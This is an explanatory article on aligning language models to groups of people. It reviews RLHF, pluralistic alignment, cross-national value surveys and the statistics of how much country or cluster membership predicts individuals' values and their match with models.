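# Aligning AI models to groups of people: how value clusters are drawn and what the drawing risks

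## Aligning a model to a group of people

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually gather judgments from many people about which answers are better and train a single model for everybody on the pooled judgments. Group alignment means adapting a model so that its answers match those of a particular group. The group might be a country, the supporters of a party, the members of an online forum, or a set of users whom an algorithm has grouped because they gave similar answers. These groups are called value clusters, meaning sets of people whom the developer treats as sharing values. Supporters of group alignment object that pooled training yields one set of values, while many users hold others.

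### What pooled training does to a minority

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, here examples of good answers. They then have the model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person to pick the better one. The two answers and the choice form a preference pair, and developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer for how much people would like it. In the last phase, they train the language model to write high-scoring answers while keeping its outputs close to those of the fine-tuned model.

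Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and each score is the same whoever is judging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the formula therefore assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism and treats real differences of opinion as noise.

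*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like nuanced caveats. The formula then fits best when the direct answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Full optimization multiplies the model's odds of giving a direct answer by 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If the starting model gave both kinds of answer equally often, the trained model reproduces the 60/40 split when β is 1, but gives the direct answer about 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

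*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test that compares models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center poll questions with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. On most topics, the nine models tested differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and one of them gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not lean the same way. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes fitting one reward model to pooled judgments as standard practice.

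For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge chatbot answers to prompts about gender. People who saw the same answer rated it differently in 85% of cases. Men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Separate models fine-tuned on the ratings of contrasting groups ended up 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points apart on toxicity or emotional awareness. The choice of raters therefore affects the model, but agreement within each group was also poor. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the toxicity ratings of every group fell between 0.33 and 0.44.

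The 2026 paper with the 60/40 example argues for fitting a model to each individual, which would avoid group averages. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, object that individual models cost too much and that most users supply too little data. They propose the community as a "middle ground". This proposal depends on the premise that people sort themselves into clusters whose members largely agree on values.

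### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can serve people who disagree. A later survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable positions on a question. In a debate over expanding access, those might be to expand it broadly, expand it with exemptions, or keep it as it is. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Somebody has to decide which positions count as reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance.

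Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a chosen standpoint. If told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, for example, it might support exemptions.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as the population does. If half of a city's residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model, asked many times, gives the three answers at those rates. One drawback is that the model often expresses common opinions even when they are harmful. Another is that it can match the whole population without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally sized groups, one 80% in favor of an option and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50/50 split.

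A group-specific model can aim at steerable pluralism, which treats the group as a standpoint, or at distributional pluralism, which treats it as a population. A single answer can be faithful to a standpoint such as "mobility first", but seldom to a whole population. Sorensen and colleagues note that people still disagree within a population that a model is steered to, and that broadly defined attributes invite stereotyping. *Hidden Consensus* makes the related point that methods built for diversity stop being plural once they reduce the acceptable answers to a single target. A model for Germans that always gives the most common German answer repeats within Germany the averaging that critics object to in pooled training.

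Some evidence suggests that ordinary alignment works against the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of 2023 models, before and after alignment training, with survey answers from the United States and Japan. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the distance from the American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 and the distance from the Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55, where 0 means identical distributions. The distances for GPT-3 hardly changed.

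### Prompting and fine-tuning for a group

The easiest way to adapt a model is to prompt it. The developer or user describes the group in the text that the model reads before it answers, without changing the model itself. Santurkar and colleagues tried three wordings. One gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, one put it in a short biographical reply, and one told the model to pretend to be a member of the group, such as a Democrat. Most models' answers moved modestly toward the group's, but the groups that the models had represented badly before were still represented badly.

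Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so that the adaptation persists from one prompt to the next. The training material can be text from a community, survey answers, or preference pairs. With pairs, a developer can fit a separate reward model for each group, or can skip the reward model by using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the language model directly on each pair, by minimizing

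−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and σ is the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and raises it more when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. To align a model to a group, the developer trains it only on pairs that the group's members judged. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, so it also assumes that the group's members share one ranking.

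### Where the groups come from

Most evidence about people's values comes from surveys. The World Values Survey has asked people about their social, political, economic, religious and cultural values since 1981, in over 120 countries (Center for Political Studies, *World Values Survey*). The European Social Survey interviews a new sample of people every two years in more than thirty nations (*About ESS*), and its questions include the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale of human values (*The Human Values Scale*, 2023). To test models against such data, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with each country's answers (*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, 2023).

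A group can be defined in three ways, each of which requires decisions that the data do not settle. The first, a natural choice with surveys, is by a label such as nationality, gender or party. The second is by membership of a community, such as a forum that people chose to join. The third is by computation, in which an algorithm compares people's answers and groups those who answered alike, without using information about who they are.

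| | Label | Community | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which trait | A category on the questionnaire | Participation in a particular forum, congregation or readership | The questions asked, and the measure of likeness between two people's answers |
| How many groups | One for each value of the label, and more when labels combine | As many as the source of the data holds | A number that the analyst or a rule selects |
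| Who drops out | People whom the survey missed or who fit no category | Non-members, and members who read but never write | People with few answers, or with answers midway between groups |
| What stands for the group | Its average, its modal answer, or all its answers in proportion | Its texts, often the most popular ones | Its centroid (the average answer profile), or a model fitted to its members |

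Labels and most algorithms place each person in exactly one group, but communities overlap. *CommunityBench* uses subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, and one user can belong to dozens. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) argues that an AI trained only on the norms of one social context will seem rude or obtuse in another. This supports adapting a model to the setting more than permanently assigning each person one model, because the same person passes through several settings in a day.

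The sample size limits how many groups can be studied reliably. The European Social Survey conducts around 1,500 interviews per country. Splitting them by two genders, five age bands and four levels of education leaves about 37 people per cell, so an observed 50% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. Wu and Bodhwani warn of a further problem with computed groups, which is that a component can predict people's choices well without corresponding to any stable value or social group.

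### How much a group says about its members

Within-group variance is the amount by which members of the same group differ on some measure. The between-group share is the fraction of all variance that group membership accounts for. If group g makes up a fraction w_g of the population and has mean μ_g and variance σ_g², and the mean of the whole population is μ, then

between-group share = Σ w_g(μ_g − μ)² / [ Σ w_g(μ_g − μ)² + Σ w_g σ_g² ]

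The result ranges from 0, when all groups have the same mean, to 1, when the members of each group are identical. Statisticians also call it eta squared, and the intraclass correlation is a closely related measure.

Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and group membership accounts for 10% of the total variance. If the group means are d apart, each lies d/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is d²/4 and its share of the total is (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4). Setting this share to 0.10 gives d = 2/3. The two distributions then overlap by about 74%, and a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the means were equal. Guessing a person's score from their group's mean gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1, compared with 1.054 when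 using the population mean, an improvement of about 5%.

Psychologists conventionally call a difference between groups "medium" at d = 0.5 and "large" at d = 0.8. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) translates these into overlaps of 80% and 69%. In its comparisons of countries, religions, age groups and other categories in World Values Survey data, the average overlap was above 90%. For two normally distributed groups of equal size and variance, a 90% overlap means that less than 2% of the variance lies between the groups.

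Small shares can still matter. In the example with 10%, members of the higher group outnumber the others nearly five to one among people who score more than two within-group standard deviations above the middle, so a rule about extreme cases would affect the groups very differently. Differences also add up across questions. With ten such questions, independent of each other within each group, an algorithm could guess a person's group correctly about 85% of the time. But it could predict any one answer from the group no better than before, because people within each group would still disagree just as much.

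Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random noise in ratings inflates within-group variance. If half of that variance in the worked example were noise, group differences would account for 18% of the variance in people's underlying attitudes. However, the inconsistency they found leaned in particular directions, and such error can also create or hide gaps between groups.

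*CommunityBench* assumes that members of a community agree, and its data allow a rough check of that assumption. It contains 12,149 items from 6,919 subreddits. Each item has about four comments as the possible answers and an estimate of how the community's votes divide among them. The average entropy, a measure of spread, is 1.54 bits, where unanimity would give 0 and an even three-way split 1.58. This suggests that the communities are not like-minded, though the figure is only indicative because Lin and Wei picked the comments for contrast and had to infer the votes from net scores.

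### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring something about individuals from a fact about their group. In the 2004 US presidential election, 62% of voters with incomes above $200,000 chose George W. Bush, against 36% of those with incomes of $15,000 or less. Yet Bush won the fifteen poorest states and John Kerry won nine of the eleven wealthiest, so someone who saw only the state results could wrongly conclude that rich people voted for Kerry. A group's average can also mislead about its members. Suppose 80% of one group score 40 and the rest score 95, while a second group is split evenly between 45 and 55. The first group has the higher mean, 51 against 50, but a random member of it has an 80% chance of scoring lower than a random member of the second.

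A group-aligned model risks this error whenever it treats a fact about the group as the user's own answer. It can also get the group wrong. Durmus and colleagues asked a 2023 Anthropic model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". Among Russians surveyed, about 31% had chosen "morally unacceptable", the same share as among Americans, and 42.1% had chosen "morally acceptable", the most common answer. Correcting the stereotype would not remove the fallacy, because a model that answered "morally acceptable" for every Russian would match the most common answer but misreport the views of the other 58%.

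## Countries as value clusters in cross-national surveys

Nationality is the easiest label for dividing people by values, because surveys record it for everyone and the large survey programs publish results by country. Whether a country works as a value cluster depends on how much values vary between countries compared with within them. Psychologists and political scientists disagree sharply about this, although they often use the same surveys.

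### Schwartz's ten values

Much of the research uses a theory by Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) describes ten types of value, each with its own motivation, arranged in a circle where neighbors are compatible and opposites conflict. For example, achievement (pursuing personal success) lies opposite universalism and benevolence (putting other people's interests first). Researchers often reduce the circle to two oppositions: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

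| Value | What people who hold it prize | Broader category | Average rank in 13 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Self-transcendence | 1 |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and nature | Self-transcendence | 2 (tied) |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | 2 (tied) |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation | 4 |
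| Conformity | Following rules and behaving properly | Conservation | 5 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | 6 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change, bordering on self-enhancement | 7 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change | 8 |
| Tradition | The customs of their religion or family | Conservation | 9 |
| Power | Wealth, status and control over others | Self-enhancement | 10 |

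Schwartz developed two questionnaires for measuring these values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of people to whom various things matter and rate how much they resemble each one. The European Social Survey includes a version with 21 portraits.

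Some respondents give high marks to everything, so researchers usually center the scores by subtracting each person's average from each of their answers. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends this for comparing the priorities of individuals or groups. A centered score measures how much someone prizes a value relative to their other values, so a person who gives every portrait the same mark scores zero on every value.

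The ranks in the table come from adult samples, some of which were narrow. The Chinese sample consisted of Shanghai factory workers, and the South African sample consisted of employed White people in Midrand. But Schwartz and Bardi found nearly the same order among schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. In 83% of samples, the average ratings correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average across nations. Countries therefore have similar average priorities, but these sample averages don't show how much individuals agree.

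### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel stress the differences between countries. Their paper *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010) places each country on a map with two dimensions, based on its average answers to the World Values Survey. The first dimension runs from traditional values (religion, national pride, obedience, respect for authority) to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values (order, economic security, conformity) to self-expression values (participation, trust, tolerance, quality of life).

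Inglehart and Welzel link the first dimension to industrialization and the second to the growth of a prosperous, knowledge-based economy. Rich countries score high on both. History also matters. Values are relatively similar within Protestant Europe, within Catholic Europe, among the Orthodox countries and among the Confucian-influenced countries. Countries keep their relative positions over time, with correlations between successive waves of the survey of 0.92 on the first dimension and 0.95 on the second.

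Each country on the map is a single point. *Between-country and Within-country Variation of Basic Human Values in Europe* (Magun and Rudnev, 2010) describes that point as an "average resident" and argues that comparisons should also account for the diversity within each country.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined that diversity in three datasets, each with a different measure of values.

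| Measure | People surveyed | Countries | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples in Europe | 19 | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz asked how much value priorities differ across countries and how much people within a country share them. They found that values varied much more within countries than between them, and that there was more consensus than disagreement about priorities across countries. They concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values.

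A value marks a country's shared culture only if people in the country agree about it and people elsewhere see it differently. Values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence met only the first condition, because people in every country generally rated them as important. Only conformity had a pattern that made it a good candidate for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings. The case for a country-specific model would therefore be strongest on questions about obedience and proper behavior, and weaker on questions about whether independence or loyalty to friends matters.

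These results could have been distorted if people in different countries use rating scales differently or judge themselves against their compatriots. Someone of average obedience in a very rule-abiding country might give a middling answer despite being more obedient than most people elsewhere, which would hide a real difference between countries. Fischer and Schwartz tested both possibilities and ruled them out as explanations.

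Research on work values gives more exact figures for how much values vary within countries. Much of it uses the framework of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who published an influential comparison of national work values in 1980. *Differences in work values* (2014) applied statistical models to individual answers and found that about 85% of the variation lay within countries. *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, a meta-analysis of 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework, put the figure at about 80%. It suggests that profession, social class, and whether a society is free or oppressed may define cultures better than country does.

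If the between-country share of variance were 15% for two equally large countries, their averages would be about 0.84 standard deviations apart and their distributions would overlap by about 67%. Knowing a person's country would reduce the typical error in guessing their score by only 8%. *Differences in work values* points out that measurement error inflates the variation within countries, so the true between-country share is probably higher. If half of the 85% of variance within countries were random error, country would account for 26% of the remaining variance.

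### The case for nations

Inglehart and Welzel wrote that differences between countries "dwarf the differences within given societies". The share of people who say God is very important in their lives ranges from 3% in the most secular countries to 98% in the most traditional. On their map of countries' values, an oval showing the average standard deviation within a country covers a tiny fraction of the area. Italy lies near the center, and most other nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations away from it.

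They also compared university-educated people with everyone else in the two most populous countries of each cultural zone. Highly educated Americans were closer to less educated Americans than to highly educated Europeans. In their regressions, nationality explained far more of the variance in these attitudes than education, occupation, income, gender or region. On this evidence, nationality could be the best single label available even if people within each country differ a great deal.

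In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) reached a similar conclusion by comparing World Values Survey data from 299 regions of 28 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. They reasoned that if national culture means little, regions should often resemble foreign regions more than other regions of their own country. When they grouped the regions by the similarity of their average values, the clusters frequently coincided with countries.

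Welzel and Minkov later joined other researchers in a general defense of nations as units of study. In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is by definition collective, so studying differences between individuals misses the point. Averaging removes random noise and arbitrary individual variation and leaves a nation's central tendency, which they call the "miracle of aggregation". *On "Nationology"* compares national culture to a gravitational field that draws people toward the central tendency while other forces also pull on them.

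### What averaging removes

The effect of averaging can be calculated. Suppose each person's answer has three parts:

answer = overall average + country effect + personal deviation

If the country effects have variance τ² and the personal deviations have variance σ², country accounts for τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the variance among individuals.

Now replace individuals with averages of n people from the same country. The country effect is the same for all of them, so it survives. Their personal deviations point in different directions and partly cancel, which cuts that variance to σ²/n. Country now accounts for

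τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

If country accounts for 15% of the variance among individuals, its share rises quickly as more people go into each average:

| People in each average | Share of variance due to country |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,500 | 99.6% |

The people are the same in every row. Averaging over 1,500 people, about the size of a national survey sample, removes nearly all the individual variation before anyone compares the countries.

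Regional averages can cluster by country even when most of the variation is between individuals. Suppose that 15% of the variance in values lies between countries, 2% between regions of the same country and 83% between people in the same region. If a survey averages the answers of 100 people in each region, country accounts for 84% of the variance among those averages. A clustering algorithm would then group most regions by country, even though country is a weak predictor of any one resident's values. Minkov and Hofstede's clusters are therefore compatible with the finding that 80% or 85% of the variation lies within countries.

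Averages can also be informative for units smaller than a country. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* used answers from 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia. The regional averages formed a dimension from individualism to collectivism, similar to the one Minkov and Hofstede's model describes among nations. Meaningful national averages therefore do not prove that the nation is the right level for grouping people.

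Averaging also helps explain why countries hold steady positions on the map. It cannot explain the oval or the distances from Italy, since Inglehart and Welzel measured both against the spread of individuals. But those distances do not justify the word "dwarf". If two equally large countries have averages one standard deviation apart, the difference between the countries accounts for 20% of the variance in their combined population. At two standard deviations the share is 50%, and it reaches 80% only at four. The oval also makes a country look less diverse than it is. If its radius is one standard deviation and the scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, it contains only about 39% of the country's people. An oval containing 95% of them would have six times the area.

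The rest of the disagreement arises largely because the researchers measured different things in different countries. The map's dimensions summarize the attitudes on which countries differ most, such as religiosity, and its countries range from very poor to very rich. Schwartz's questions are about abstract goals that people endorse nearly everywhere. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt report in the working paper *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* that European countries' average scores on Schwartz's dimensions differ by much less than two standard deviations.

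Critics accuse Inglehart and Welzel of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring relationships among individuals from group data. They reply, fairly, that averaging attitudes is no more suspect than calculating income per head, as long as nobody makes that inference. They wanted to explain why some countries are democracies, and democracy is an attribute of countries. But a chatbot answers one person at a time, so the individual variation that averaging removes is most of what matters.

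Schwartz draws a different conclusion from the low between-country shares. In later work he treats culture as a normative value system that exists outside individuals and reaches them through institutions such as schools, laws and markets. People respond to these pressures differently because their temperaments and experiences differ, so disagreement within a country does not show that it has no culture. On this view, the average answer is indirect evidence of the norms that everyone there faces. This definition preserves the idea of national culture, but it offers little support for using national models to match users' own values. A model aligned to culture in this sense would reflect a society's expectations of its members, which many of them may not share.

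### Sorting people before comparing countries

Magun and colleagues tried to avoid national averages. They sorted Europeans into classes by their values, ignoring nationality, and then counted how many members of each class lived in each country.

Latent class analysis assumes that a population is a mixture of hidden classes, each with a size and a typical answer to every question. It also assumes that answers to different questions are independent within a class, so the classes account for all the correlations in the data. Software searches for the sizes and typical answers that make the observed responses most probable. When the answers are numerical scores, statisticians call the method latent profile analysis.

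The fitted model gives each person a probability of belonging to each class:

P(class k | answers) = π_k f_k(x₁) f_k(x₂) … f_k(x_m) / [the same product summed over all classes]

π_k is the size of class k, and f_k(x) is how probable the answer x is among its members. If two equally large classes have typical scores of +1 and −1 on every question, with a standard deviation of 1, someone who scores 0.5 on one question has a 73% chance of belonging to the higher class. A second score of 0.5 raises that chance to 88%. With 21 questions, the model can place many people with confidence, although the class of some remains uncertain.

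The working paper covers 61,299 people in 33 countries, mostly from the 2008–2009 round of the European Social Survey. Magun and colleagues applied the method to centered answers to the 21 portraits. They added classes until the seventh did not significantly improve the fit, so they settled on six.

| Class | Share of Europeans | Typical preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Strongly self-transcendence over self-enhancement; moderately openness over conservation |
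| 2 | 9% | Strongly self-transcendence over self-enhancement; very strongly conservation over openness |
| 3 | 15% | Very strongly self-transcendence over self-enhancement; weakly conservation over openness |
| 4 | 38% | Weak preferences throughout |
| 5 | 23% | Moderately self-transcendence over self-enhancement; moderately conservation over openness |
| 6 | 5% | Weakly self-enhancement over self-transcendence; moderately openness over conservation |

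All six classes had members in every country, but in Turkey, for example, three of them each made up only 1% or 2% of the population. Classes 1 and 3 together made up 45% of people in the Nordic countries and 41% in Western Europe, but 16% around the Mediterranean and 12% in post-Communist countries. Their combined share of a country's population correlated at 0.85 with national income per head.

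Class 3 included 36% of people in France and 4% in Russia. In a group with equal numbers of French and Russian people, nine in ten members of class 3 would be French. Nationality would still not predict class membership well, since 64% of French people belong to other classes. In this group, country would account for 16% of the variance in class 3 membership.

The largest class, class 4, is hard to interpret. After centering, its members' answers differed from zero by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 1.5 in class 2. Some of these people may have no strong priorities, and others may give similar marks to every portrait. Magun and colleagues acknowledge that such response styles probably play a part, but argue that the answers are still informative because people also differ in which values they rate above their own average. The class's average profile would provide little information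 for fitting a model, because its members mainly share weak preferences.

The number of classes changed to five when Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016) published the work in a journal, using data from 29 countries. They still concluded that every country was internally diverse, but only "most" countries had a non-zero probability of containing members of all five classes. According to *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values* (Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues, 2021), they also added a "method factor" to the statistical model, which is meant to separate people's response styles from their values. The change in countries or the change in model could have altered the number of classes.

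Schmidt and colleagues found eight clusters in a later round of the same survey. They fitted models with 3 to 20 clusters to the answers of 41,293 people, using two versions of the method. Two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity kept improving up to 20 clusters. The test that Magun and colleagues had used stopped favoring extra clusters at the ninth, but favored them again at the eleventh. By one measure, the clusters were most compact and well separated when there were eight. Schmidt and colleagues chose eight partly because the additional profiles made sense under Schwartz's theory, and they note that other ways of handling response styles led to fewer clusters.

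The best number of classes also depended on what they were used for. Their association with demographic traits leveled off at about five classes, while their association with attitudes and opinions leveled off at eight or nine. Results like these suggest that people's values vary fairly continuously, without obvious gaps between groups, so a developer who builds one model per class would largely be choosing the number of classes rather than finding it in the data.

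### How well country predicts a match with a model

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, extend the debate to language models. They used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the 2023–2024 European Social Survey. They avoided the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen its questions and results in training. There is also better evidence that the questions in the European survey's values scale work alike in different countries. They cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who found such evidence lacking for the World Values Survey's value orientations outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This is a further reason for caution about distances on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

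They put the survey questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, 20 times each and always in English, and took each model's most frequent answer. For a question with R possible answers, they scored the match between a person's answer and a model's as

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R

and then averaged the scores over all the questions that every model had answered. The average match for the whole population ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. Across the ten models, people in Sweden matched best and people in Bulgaria worst, with a gap of about 0.09. This was larger than the gap between any two groups on a single demographic trait, such as the 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims.

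Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in individual match scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. These percentages describe variation in how well people match a model, which is different from variation in their values. If a model chooses 3 on a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and one who answers 5 both get a match of 0.6, although they hold opposite views. The respondents and their values were the same in all ten calculations, so the differences in these percentages must come from the models' answers. Mistral Large, for example, tends to answer near the middle of the scale, so its match scores depend heavily on how extreme a person's answers are and less on which side the person takes.

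Differences in education, income, religion and other measured traits explained little of the gaps between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same demographic mix, the gaps hardly shrank. For every model, country alone explained about as much of the variance in match as fifteen demographic traits combined, or more. Country and demographics together explained between 27.8% and 42.8% of the variance, leaving more than half unexplained.

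How much country explained depended heavily on the choice of questions. The full set included gay rights, climate change and European unification, on which people's answers may reflect their country's politics and media. When Wightman and colleagues used only Schwartz's 21 portraits, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less than demographics did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country remained far more informative than demographics. Wightman and colleagues conclude that nations are not the most important divisions to work on for developers who want to represent Schwartz's basic values more evenly.

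## Meta's study of preferred chatbot answers in five countries

Surveys such as the European Social Survey record what people value in general, which may differ from what they want a chatbot to write. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot preferences more directly by showing 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several chatbot answers and asking them to pick one. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which develops the Llama models.

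### Sixty prompts with four answers each

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country. The samples matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as a three-day itinerary for New York or help with talking to one's mother. Each participant saw a random 20 of them and chose among four short answers to each. Participants read everything in their own country's language, but in India half read English and half read Hindi.

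Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four answers to each prompt, including one default answer. For the other three, the researchers told the model to express different positions on a value dimension, then picked answers by hand and labeled them, usually one for each pole and one "balanced". Of the 60 prompts, 18 contrasted traditional with secular-rational values and 24 contrasted survival with self-expression values, the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For the New York itinerary, the survival answer recommended famous landmarks and warned against unfamiliar neighborhoods, while the self-expression answer recommended underground music venues in Brooklyn.

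The researchers had first tested four value dimensions with about 200 people per country, who could also write their own preferred answer. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions distinguished people's preferences best, so the main analysis uses only those.

A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of these numbers, excluding prompts where they picked the default answer. Someone who always chose the balanced answer got the same score, 0.5, as someone who chose each pole half the time.

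### One peak, with people in every quadrant

The two scores place each person in one of four quadrants. In all five countries, a substantial share of people fell clearly within each quadrant. But the distribution had a single peak, close to the balanced answer, so people did not form separate groups.

The distributions also looked much the same from country to country, although countries differ widely on these dimensions in Inglehart and Welzel's map. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday prompts explain the difference. The map is based on questions about topics such as God, abortion and national pride, which have little bearing on everyday questions such as what to cook for dinner.

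For prompts like these, a country-specific model would have few national differences to adapt to. A model tuned to the average Italian and one tuned to the average Indian would both give answers close to the balanced one, and each would suit people far from the middle as badly as one shared model would. Country accounts for only about 3% of the variance in whether people chose the default answer, although the rate was 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India.

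Splitting people by their values would match their preferences more closely than splitting them by country, but the borders between quadrants would run through the range where scores are most concentrated. Someone who scores 0.45 on both dimensions would get the opposite model from someone who scores 0.55, even though they nearly agree, and the second person would share a model with people who score 1. When scores cluster around a single peak, a setting that users could adjust by degrees would fit people better than four fixed models.

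### How reliable the scores are

Each score is an average of very few choices. A participant saw about six prompts on the first dimension and eight on the second. If Americans picked the default equally often on every kind of prompt, only about two non-default choices per American remained on the first dimension and three on the second.

With so few choices, chance alone could produce both findings. If everyone picked at random among the three labeled answers, twice on one dimension and three times on the other, the scores would still peak at 0.5 on both dimensions, and about 12% of people would fall strictly inside each quadrant. The observed pattern is therefore weak evidence that individuals have stable preferences that differ from other people's.

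Averaging can also hide camps. Suppose half the population picks the traditional answer 50% of the time, the balanced one 30% and the secular-rational one 20%, while the other half does the reverse. The two camps' average scores would be 0.35 and 0.65, but with three choices per person the combined distribution would have one peak, at 0.5. If one camp had always picked the traditional answer and the other the secular-rational one, every score would have been 0 or 1. The single peak therefore rules out stark polarization over these prompts but is compatible with two moderately different groups. To tell whether there are two such groups or only one, researchers would have to check whether people who choose the traditional answer on some prompts also tend to choose it on others.

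The answers differed in usefulness as well as in values. When the prompt asked how to change a flat tire, the default answer gave the main steps. The survival answer promised a step-by-step guide but contained no steps, and the self-expression answer described the job as potentially "meditative". On the origin of mitochondria, the traditional answer credited a "divine hand", an explanation that even a religious biology student might reject. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on grounds other than values, and might have chosen differently if they had written the prompts themselves.

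The researchers also fixed the dimensions in advance. If people form camps over humor, bluntness or party politics, these scores would not reveal them.

### Why the models matched 41% of the scores

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, and collected 20 answers per prompt from each. GPT-4o scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with the balanced answer that participants had seen. Its scores matched the researchers' hand labels 80–84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values.

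To calculate the match with people, the researchers took the lowest score any model received on each dimension. They found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% had chosen answers that were, on average, more traditional or more survival-minded than those of any model.

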